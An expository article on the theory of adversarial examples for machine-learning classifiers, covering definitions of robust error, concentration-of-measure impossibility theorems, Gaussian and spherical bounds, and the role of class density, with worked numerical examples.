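# Information-theoretic limits on adversarial robustness: when every classifier has adversarial examples

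## What adversarial examples are and what it means to rule them out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, two photographs look identical to a person, but the classifier labels one correctly and labels the other an ostrich. Engineers have tried for more than a decade to build classifiers without this weakness, and have partly succeeded. Since 2018, theorists have studied whether complete success is possible. In some mathematical settings it is impossible, because every classifier that makes even occasional errors has adversarial examples close to most inputs, regardless of how it was trained or how much computing power was used. In other settings robust classifiers do exist, and any obstacle lies in finding them. Researchers disagree about which of these settings real photographs or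 real text resemble.

### Inputs, labels and distances

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of n numbers, and n is its dimension. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has n = 784. The theory assumes that every input has a true label, written c(x), and that inputs are drawn at random from a data distribution, which fixes how probable each one is. The error region is the set of inputs on which h(x) differs from c(x), and the classifier's ordinary error η is the probability that an input drawn from the distribution falls in that region. Nobody who builds a classifier knows c or the distribution in full. A learning algorithm receives only m labelled training examples from which to choose h.

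The attacker starts from an ordinary input x and may replace it with any x′ within distance r, the perturbation budget. Three distances recur in the literature. Hamming distance, also written ℓ0, is the number of coordinates that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than r.

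The choice of distance matters a good deal. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 brightness values, three per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 moves the picture by 1 in all three distances. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, moves it by 3,072 in Hamming distance, about 1.74 in ℓ2 and only 0.03 in ℓ∞. We therefore learn little about one distance from a theorem about another until we convert the allowed size of the change.

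Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a label of their choosing. In a random selection of pictures, they got AlexNet to label every one "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale. On handwritten digits, tailored changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with about sixteen times the spread, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

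Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a simple sum accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every coordinate by r, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the total by r times n times the average size of a weight. With illustrative values of n = 150,000 and weights of size 0.01, and with r = 0.007, the shift is 10.5. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used r = 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and it corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit picture file.

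The same approach applies to inputs made of words or counts. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published at a conference in 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector used the counts of about 100 keywords in a file's internal structure. Removing content could corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the budget was the number of additions. Linear detectors, which use a weighted sum of the counts, almost always classified a malicious file as harmless after 5 to 10 additions.

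### From broken defences to the question of existence

The field predates both 2013 papers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. The new findings in 2013 were that the best image classifiers at the time failed on changes no one could see, and that such changes existed for every network and sample Szegedy and colleagues tried.

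Researchers quickly proposed defences, and others broke them about as quickly. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places at the start of a persistent cycle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. An attacker usually finds adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's loss. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient less useful to attackers but did not remove the adversarial examples. Attacks designed to work around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020)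 broke thirteen more defences, although their inventors had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it.

Adversarial training has held up better. The learner attacks its own classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. As of April 2026, the top model labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack, while a model with ordinary training scored 94.78% and 0%. That is real progress, but the top model still labels about a fifth of the pictures correctly only until they are altered in ways that hardly anyone would notice. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls even this "toy" problem "largely unsolved to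 this day". Attackers outside a laboratory also need not keep to a budget, and the paper regards resistance to such bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

We cannot tell from broken defences whether engineers have not yet found the right method or no such method exists. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it means excluding every attack. Similarly, breaking thirteen defences is not enough to show that every possible classifier can be broken; that takes a theorem. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give the race between attacks and defences as their reason for asking whether anyone could ever find robust classifiers, "if they exist at all".

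### Three versions of robust error

Robust error is the probability that an attacker with budget r can succeed on a random input. The difficulty is in the word "succeed". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in circulation, which differ in what they compare with the classifier's output on the altered input. In each, the attacker succeeds on x if some x′ within distance r of it satisfies the condition:

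- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the altered input's own true label;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the output on the altered input differs from the true label of the original;
- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the output has merely changed.

A toy spam filter shows how much these can differ. Three bits describe each message: whether it asks for a password, whether it contains a link, and whether it uses the word "urgent". All eight combinations are equally likely. A message is spam if and only if it asks for a password, but the filter flags it only when all three features are present. The attacker may flip one bit, so r = 1 in Hamming distance.

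| Message | True label | Filter's label | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | fine | fine | yes | no | no |
| 001 | fine | fine | yes | no | no |
| 010 | fine | fine | yes | no | no |
| 011 | fine | fine | no | yes | yes |
| 100 | spam | fine | yes | yes | no |
| 101 | spam | fine | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | spam | fine | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | spam | spam | yes | yes | yes |
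| Robust error | | | 7/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 |

The message 011 is harmless and contains a link and the word "urgent". If the attacker adds a request for a password, the message becomes spam, and the filter correctly flags it. Because the filter has made no mistake, this is not an adversarial example under the error-region definition, but it is one under the other two. If the attacker adds a password request to 000, that message also becomes spam, but the filter still lets it through. Only the error-region definition counts this as an adversarial example.

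A perfect filter flags exactly those messages that contain a password request. Its error region is empty, so its robust error in the error-region sense is 0 at any budget. But flipping the password bit changes its output on all eight messages, so its corrupted-instance error and prediction-change error are both 1. Likewise, a proof that every classifier has high corrupted-instance error may mean only that the budget is large enough to turn members of one class into members of another, which is a property of the classes rather than a defect in the classifiers.

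The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget. Both conditions usually hold for photographs and invisible changes, except for the few pictures the classifier already gets wrong, so experimenters seldom worry about the distinction. In other settings, the definitions can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed rules like the toy filter's, which require every feature on a list to be present, on random bit strings. If the true rule lists 5 features and the classifier's rule lists 100, changing the classifier's output takes 50 flips on average, while reaching an actual mistake takes at most 6, so the prediction-change measure makes the classifier look at least eight times as robust as it is.

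Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, and Mahloujifar and colleagues prove their theorems with it. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for changed predictions, and Athalye and colleagues compare the output with the original picture's true label. Pydi (2022) returned to the subject in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* because some definitions in the literature still lacked mathematical rigour.

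### "For every classifier there is an attack"

In a typical impossibility theorem, for every classifier h with ordinary error at least η, a random input lies within distance r of an adversarial example with at least some stated probability. The adversarial example x′ can depend on h, because the attacker chooses it after inspecting h, so two classifiers may have entirely different adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks they had trained separately, even on different data, but this is a finding about the networks people actually train, and the theorems neither assume nor imply it. Under the error-region definition, no single altered input could fool every classifier, since the function that always returns the true label classifies it correctly.

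That same perfect function is why theorems using the error-region definition require η to be above zero. Apart from that condition, they apply to every classifier, including networks of any size, lookup tables and functions that no computer could evaluate, so neither better training nor more data can get around them. The only way to avoid such a theorem's conclusion is to dispute its assumptions about the data distribution, the distance, the budget or η. The broadest of these results, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, assumes concentration of measure, a geometric property under which any set of moderate probability lies close to almost every point.

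### Existence, data and time

Suppose that no such theorem applies to the task at hand. A robust classifier may then exist and still be out of reach, because m training examples do not contain enough information to single it out. Learning theorists usually gauge how many examples a learner needs by the VC dimension d of the class of candidate classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. (Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.)

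Or the information may be there, but searching through the candidates may take too long. An algorithm is usually considered fast enough if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Attackers also have limited time, so whether anyone can find adversarial examples in polynomial time is a separate question from whether they exist.

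Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four mutually exclusive explanations of why all known classifiers are vulnerable, and most positions in the debate fit somewhere on their list:

1. There is no robust classifier.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but finding one takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough in principle, but the computation is intractable.
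4. Neither data nor computation is the obstacle, and researchers have yet to find the right algorithm.

For a given task, distance and budget, at most one of these explanations can be right, because each assumes that those above it are false. But one explanation could be right about photographs and another about spam.

Bubeck and colleagues cite human vision as evidence against the claim that no robust classifier exists. People recognise objects with few errors, and small perturbations seem not to affect them. The argument is strong for photographs, though a little circular, because human judgement also defines a photograph's true label. A human observer is therefore a perfect classifier by convention, with no error region for an attacker to reach. In practice people do make mistakes, and Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images that confuse viewers who have little time to look. The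 argument also does not apply to the abstract distributions for which theorists have proved impossibility.

Results are mixed on whether robust learning needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues built a task in which it needs more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption on the data, a learner with unlimited time needs relatively few examples whenever a robust classifier exists. They support the computational explanation with an artificial task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but that a broad family of efficient algorithms cannot learn robustly. This shows that the explanation can hold for some task, but not whether it holds for photographs.

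RobustBench scores have risen steadily, from 44% accuracy under attack for a well-known 2018 model to almost 74%. This offers some encouragement to those who hope that only a better algorithm is missing, but it is also consistent with the view that robustness is mainly a matter of data, because the current leader was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Attackers with unlimited and limited computing power

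The four items in the list concern the learner. They and all three definitions of robust error assume an attacker who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Diochnos and colleagues stress that the definitions require only that a suitable x′ exists, and that finding it might be infeasible. A classifier with low robust error in this sense is information-theoretically robust, meaning that most inputs have no adversarial example.

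Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define a weaker property using a game borrowed from cryptography. A challenger draws training examples, runs the learning algorithm to obtain h, and draws a fresh input x. The attacker receives x, may query h freely, and then submits some x′. The attacker wins if x′ is within the budget and h misclassifies it. The learner has computational robustness if no polynomial-time attacker wins with probability much above some base value, such as the ordinary error η, which an attacker achieves by submitting x unchanged.

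Information-theoretic robustness implies computational robustness, but the converse does not hold. A theorem that every classifier has adversarial examples therefore does not rule out computational robustness, because those examples might be too hard to find. Similarly, every scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key is insecure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but people rely on such schemes because no real attacker has it. Whether adversarial examples can be made equally hard to find is a separate question. The seven defences that relied on spoiled gradients in effect tried to do this, though not by design, but attackers could still find the examples.

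Published measurements of robustness do not always separate the two properties. A robust accuracy of 73.71% on RobustBench means that a set of attacks, run for a limited time, failed on that share of the pictures, and a better attack could lower the figure. Proving that a picture has no adversarial example within the budget is much harder. One older model on the leaderboard has such a proof for 32.24% of the pictures, and it labels only 44.73% correctly without an attack.

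## Why a small error region lies close to almost every input

The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable depends only on the size of the classifier's error region. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every input is a short distance from that 1%, whatever the region's shape. There is no remote corner where a good learning algorithm could confine the errors, as there can be in one or two dimensions. Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this geometric fact into a general theorem with a proof of a few lines.

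### Expansion and concentration

The r-expansion of the error region E, written E(r), is the set of all points within distance r of E. Under the error-region definition, an attacker with budget r succeeds on an input exactly when that input lies in E(r), so robust error is the probability of E(r). The question is then how little a set of probability η can grow when expanded by r.

The concentration function α(r) is the largest probability that can lie farther than r from a set of probability at least one half. A distribution has concentration of measure when α(r) drops almost to zero while r is still small compared with the usual distance between two inputs.

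A single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 does not have this property. The half that grows least is an interval at one end, such as 0 to ½, and expanding it by r leaves ½ − r of the range uncovered. α(r) therefore falls below 1% only when r exceeds 0.49, nearly half the range.

A string of ones and zeros recording 10,000 tosses of a fair coin provides a comparison, with Hamming distance as the measure of change. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50. Independent deviations mostly cancel, so almost every string falls in a narrow band around the middle. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones. A string with 5,116 ones is 116 changes away from that half, and only about 1% of strings have more ones. The half consists of all strings within 5,000 changes of the all-zeros string, and Harper proved in 1966 that sets of this kind (all strings within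 some number of changes of a fixed string) grow least among sets of the same size. So α(r) falls to about 1% once r reaches 117, or little more than 1% of the coordinates.

### The theorem and its proof

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that if a classifier has ordinary error η and α(r₁) is less than η, then its robust error at budget r₁ is more than one half. If, in addition, α(r₂) is at most γ, its robust error at budget r₁ + r₂ is at least 1 − γ.

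The first part is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that E(r₁) has probability at most one half. Let S be the set of all inputs outside it, so that S has probability at least one half.
2. Since S is that large, the concentration function applies to it. The r₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(r₁), which is more than 1 − η.
3. The error region E has probability η. The probabilities of E and the expansion of S add up to more than 1, so the two sets must have a point z in common.
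4. Because z is in the expansion of S, some y in S lies within r₁ of z. But z is an error, which puts y within r₁ of an error and hence in E(r₁). This contradicts the choice of S as everything outside E(r₁).

For the second part, E(r₁) has probability above one half, so by the definition of the concentration function, the points farther than r₂ from E(r₁) have total probability at most α(r₂) ≤ γ. Every other point is within r₂ of E(r₁), and therefore within r₁ + r₂ of E by the triangle inequality, which completes the proof.

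α(r) is defined only for sets of probability at least one half, and the error region E of any useful classifier is much smaller. The proof gets round this by applying α(r) to the complement. It does not require E to consist of errors, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E could be any undesirable set of inputs.

The argument also doesn't show how to find z. Mahloujifar (2019) therefore calls these results "existential" in the research summary *A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Machine Learning*, although he and others later found polynomial-time attacks for some of the same distributions.

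### Lévy families and the square root of n

To get numbers out of the theorem, one needs a bound on α(r) for the distribution at hand. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for many distributions since Paul Lévy first noticed the effect on high-dimensional spheres, in work published in 1951. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension n, with

α(r) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂ r² n)

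for some constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. Distances here are scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart. Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving gives r₁, and doing the same with γ gives r₂. The budget that suffices for robust error 1 − γ is any r above

r₁ + r₂ = (√ln(k₁/η) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂ n).

(Mahloujifar and colleagues print a slightly smaller radius in the statement of this result, with both logarithms under a single root, but their proof needs the sum of the two roots.)

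For fixed η and γ, the necessary change shrinks like 1/√n when distance is divided by n. Other texts say that it grows like √n because Hamming distance is usually not scaled, and typical distances are then of order n (two random bit strings differ in about n/2 places). An attacker needs a few hundred changes when n = 10,000 and a few thousand when n = 1,000,000, which is about one tenth the share of the input.

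The long list of normal Lévy families includes the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, the Gaussian distribution, every product distribution under Hamming distance, and random permutations. Earlier theorems about spheres, Gaussian inputs and random bit strings follow as special cases. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural distributions seem "more likely to be Lévy families than not", but that depends on what counts as natural. If half the probability sits in one compact cluster and half in another, with a wide gap between them, then α(r) stays at one half until r is large enough to cross the gap, and the theorem gives no useful bound for an accurate classifier. Photographs are not on the list, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concludes from measurements that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers.

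### Changing 3% of the coordinates

Take inputs with n = 10,000 independent coordinates and a classifier with η = 1%. The coordinates can be bits, brightness values or words, and each can have its own distribution. For this setting Talagrand proved an inequality that applies to small sets directly, without the detour through one half:

robust error ≥ 1 − exp(−r²/n)/η.

For robust error of 99%, exp(−r²/n) must be at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With n = 10,000, this means r² must be at least n ln(10,000), or about 92,103, so r = 304 is enough. An attacker who can change 304 of the 10,000 coordinates, about 3%, can therefore raise a classifier's error from 1% to 99%.

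The bound has a sharp threshold. At 200 changes the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality gives no information. At 231 changes it guarantees a robust error of at least 52%, and at 250 it guarantees at least 81%.

The same example shows how much precision the general theorem loses by covering more cases. Talagrand's inequality implies α(r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/n), so each of the two steps in the proof requires 231 changes, for a total of 462. In the special case of uniform random bits, Diochnos and colleagues used the exact isoperimetric inequality and needed only about 2.34√n, or 234. The coin-toss picture explains this figure. The 1% error region that is hardest to reach consists of the strings with at most 4,883 ones, and 99% of strings have at most 5,116, a difference of 233. An average string is only about 117 changes from an error. All of these numbers are of order √n and differ only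 in the constant.

The same geometry applies to training sets. A training set of m independently drawn examples is a random point whose m coordinates are the labelled examples. The error region is now the set of training sets from which a given learning algorithm produces a bad classifier, or one that mislabels a particular input. If a random training set falls in this region with probability δ, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that an attacker can move it there with probability at least 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m ln(1/(δγ))) examples. With m = 10,000 and with δ and γ both at 1%, that is again 304 examples. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them. However, the attacker must see the entire training set before choosing what to replace, which is a strong assumption when the data come from many sources.

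### A Gaussian input of length 100

In a standard Gaussian distribution, each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With n = 10,000, almost every input has a length close to √n = 100. The attacker now has an ℓ2 budget and can alter every coordinate a little.

The relevant fact is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s: among all sets of a given probability, half-spaces grow least when expanded. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. A half-space of probability η has its boundary at a distance of −Φ⁻¹(η) from the centre, and expanding it by r just slides the boundary by r. For every classifier, therefore,

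robust error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(η) + r).

For η = 1%, Φ⁻¹(η) is −2.33. A budget of 2.33 gives robust error of at least 50%, and a budget of 4.65 gives at least 99%. The larger budget is less than 5% of the input's length. The formula does not depend on the dimension, so 4.65 is also enough in a million dimensions, where inputs have a length of about 1,000.

A classifier whose error region is a half-space attains the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved. Even this flat boundary, the best possible one here, leaves almost every input within 4.65 of an error. Adversarial examples therefore need not come from networks drawing overly irregular boundaries.

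The inequality also applies to real photographs if one first adds Gaussian noise to them, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues did in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). The noisy versions of a single photograph follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so one doesn't need to know how photographs in general are distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per brightness value and a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy versions, at least half of those versions must lie within 0.23 of an error. The noise itself typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, by 5.54, more than twenty times as far.

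Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using 1,000 noisy versions of each test picture. The distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows, so the networks' error rates on noisy pictures were enough to explain their nearby errors. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly by reducing the error rate on noisy pictures.

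However, the inequality covers only the noisy images, not the clean one at the centre. In experiments, Ford and colleagues found a similar relationship for clean images, with at least one exception. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small changes to clean images better than an ordinary network did, but it was less accurate under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, scoring 78.2% against the ordinary network's 96.9%.

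### Two concentric spheres

Using noise avoids the problem of the unknown data distribution. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) instead invented a task whose distribution they knew completely. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from. The correct rule is to compare the point's distance from the centre with any threshold between the two radii. The main experiments used n = 500 dimensions.

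A trained network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient towards an error, staying on the sphere so that the true label could not change. They found errors at an average distance of about 0.18, while two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart. The results depended heavily on the dimension. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the trained networks reached a point where the search found no errors, and with exactly 100, the average distance to an error levelled off at around 0.7.

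The theory for this task is related to the Gaussian bound. Among error regions that cover a fraction η of a sphere's area, the one with the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so the greatest average distance is about −Φ⁻¹(η)/√n. With n = 500 and η = 1%, this is 0.10. Nearly all of the sphere's area is near the equator, so even a cap with only 1% of the area reaches nearly to the equator.

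Gilmer and colleagues compared three kinds of network with this optimum, training each on five different amounts of data and measuring it at various points along the way. All of them came close to the theoretical curve wherever the error rate was large enough to measure. One had eight layers and 29 million parameters, and another was a very simple network that computes a weighted sum of squares, but the relation between error rate and distance was much the same. (The network with no errors in 20 million points cannot be placed exactly on the curve. At an error rate of one in ten million, the optimal distance would be 0.23.)

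The simple network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a weight, and compares the sum with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every weight lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1, but it can classify nearly all random points correctly if the weights are right on average, because a random point spreads its length over all the coordinates. In 2,000 dimensions, such a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker causes an error by shifting some of the input's length into coordinates with the wrong weights.

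The experiment gives mixed evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. It confirms that trained networks behave as the geometry predicts, and it shows that adversarial examples can arise without any oddity of photographs. But the task has a perfect solution, and a robust one can be learned. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that makes almost no errors on the two spheres, with or without an attacker, from a modest amount of data. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius R are nearly always about R√2 apart, a pattern that small changes to the input barely affect. The theorem allows this because it ties robust error to ordinary error but sets no minimum for ordinary error. Gilmer and colleagues likewise conclude that the only defence on this task is to make fewer errors. They do not extend the theorem to photographs,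 and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

### How small the error rate would have to be

If the only defence is to make fewer errors, robustness improves very slowly. As η falls, the necessary change grows roughly as the square root of ln(1/η). The table gives the budgets that guarantee 99% robust error in the two examples with n = 10,000.

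| Ordinary error η | Changed coordinates, out of 10,000 | ℓ2 change to a Gaussian input of length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 304 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 372 | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 430 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 504 | 8.32 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 712 | 11.59 |

If a classifier errs on one in a billion inputs, an attacker can defeat it on almost every input by changing about 5% of the coordinates. To withstand changes to 1,000 coordinates, or 10%, on even half of its inputs, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻⁴³. In general, if the error rate shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n, the share of coordinates an attacker needs to change approaches zero as n grows.

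Present classifiers are far from such rates on photographs. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of standard deviation 0.15, and it mislabelled 22.5% of new pictures with the same noise. They calculated that, even with very heavy noise (a standard deviation of 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for typical noisy pictures to be more than an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the nearest error. More data may not be a practical solution. Mahloujifar describes a learning problem in which a polynomial number of examples is enough for low ordinary error, but low robust error requires exponentially many.

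The argument is much weaker for small budgets, though, and a lower error rate does help there. In the Gaussian example, a budget of 1 (about 1% of the input's length) guarantees a robust error of only 9% when η is 1%. When η is one in a million, the guarantee falls below 0.01%, and a classifier whose error region is a half-space, as described above, would do no worse than that. Under Hamming distance, the product bound gives no guarantee for 100 changes unless the classifier errs on more than 37% of inputs. A defender who only has to resist changes well below the threshold can therefore reasonably hope to succeed by improving ordinary accuracy.

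The argument does not apply when η = 0, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. Other theorems start from the size of the classes, and some of them apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

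## Classes that fill the input space

Suppose the members of a class are spread widely over the space of possible inputs, and the classifier assigns that class at most half of the space. Most members must then lie near the edge of the region assigned to their class, wherever the classifier draws it, so a small change can move them out. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, first for points on a sphere and then for images.

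### A proof on the sphere

Let every input be a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and let each class have its own distribution there. The peak density V of a class is the highest density it reaches anywhere, divided by the density of the uniform distribution. A class that covers the whole sphere evenly has V = 1, and one that covers a tenth of it evenly has V = 10. Distances run along the surface. (Straight-line distances are shorter, so the result holds for them too.)

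1. Let R be the part of the sphere that the classifier assigns to the class. If R covers at most half of the sphere, everything outside R covers at least half.
2. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, no set of that size grows less than a half-sphere does. The r-expansion of a half-sphere leaves out at most a fraction √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)r²/2) of the sphere.
3. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in R and farther than r from everything outside R. All safe members therefore lie in the fraction that the expansion leaves out.
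4. The class can place at most V times that fraction of its probability there.

So a random member of the class is either misclassified or within r of an input that the classifier assigns to another class, with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)r²/2).

When n = 3,072 and ten classes share the sphere equally (so V = 10), a budget of 0.05 defeats the classifier on at least 86% of the class, and a budget of 0.07 defeats it on at least 99.7%. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.57 apart.

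The proof does not use the error rate η or need the extra step in the general concentration theorem, because the set to expand already covers half of the space. The tradeoff is that Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, so if the ten classes tile the sphere, the attacker can succeed even against a perfect classifier by producing a genuine member of another class.

### Pictures as points in a cube

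A picture with n brightness values between 0 and 1 is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. The cube has volume 1, so the uniform density is 1, and the peak density U of a class is simply the highest value its density takes. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance r with probability at least

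1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

(The theorem as printed has −2πr² in the exponent. This is a misprint, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.)

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube, and this shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A budget of r in the cube therefore corresponds to a budget of at least 2.5r in the Gaussian space, where the inequality applies.

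With U = 1 and r = 1, the guarantee is 99.3%. The formula does not include the dimension, but distances in the cube grow with it. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, two random points are about 22.6 apart, so r = 1 is less than 5% of the usual distance. U = 1 means that one class fills the whole cube, so any second class would overlap it. If ten classes share the cube equally without overlapping, then U = 10 and the guarantee at r = 1 is 93%.

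An attacker may also want to choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to this case and found that it requires little extra distance. If the classifier assigns the target class a fraction v of the cube, an additional distance of about √(ln(1/v)/π) is enough. The additional distance is 0.86 when the class fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 when it fills a thousandth, in any dimension.

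### Peak density decides the outcome

The necessary budget grows only with the square root of ln U, but U can be enormous in high dimensions. A class that occupies a thousandth of the cube has U = 1,000, and the attacker needs 1.71 instead of 0.95 for a 99% guarantee. A class spread evenly over a sub-cube with sides of 0.9 has a peak density of more than 10¹⁴⁰, because the sub-cube's volume is only 0.9³⁰⁷².

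At r = 10, a budget large enough to change the average pixel value by about 0.18, the bound guarantees nothing for any class that is uniform on a sub-cube with sides below about 0.90. At r = 1, the same is true for sides below 0.998. The table gives the budgets that guarantee success on 99% of a class when n = 3,072. Its last column uses the corresponding theorem for Hamming distance, where the probability of success is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−r²/n).

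| Class spread evenly over | ℓ2 budget | Changed values, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole cube | 0.95 | 128 |
| a tenth of the cube | 1.25 | 153 |
| a thousandth of the cube | 1.71 | 194 |
| a sub-cube with sides of 0.9 | 10.16 | 1,006 |
| a sub-cube with sides of 0.5 | 26.04 | 2,561 |

In the last row, the attacker may move a picture farther than the typical distance between two random pictures, or rewrite 83% of its values, and neither change is small.

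An empty bound doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. Suppose a camera never recorded the top tenth of the brightness scale. Every class would lie in the same sub-cube with sides of 0.9, and U would be enormous, but we could rescale the brightness values and recover nearly the original guarantee. A defender benefits when different classes occupy different small regions with enough space between them. Later positive theorems make this condition precise.

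Photographs appear to occupy small regions of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the pictures of each class in a box fitted to their main directions of variation. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average box in each of three collections had the same volume as a cube with sides of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. With such volumes, the ℓ2 bound is vacuous until the budget r reaches about 28. Shafahi and colleagues anticipated a more extreme case, in which pictures lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which makes U infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel to give the data some volume, then attacking the noisy pictures. This makes the formula usable but hardly informative. For a class that consists of one picture plus noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, the bound is vacuous until r is about 52, and opposite corners of the input cube are only 55 apart.

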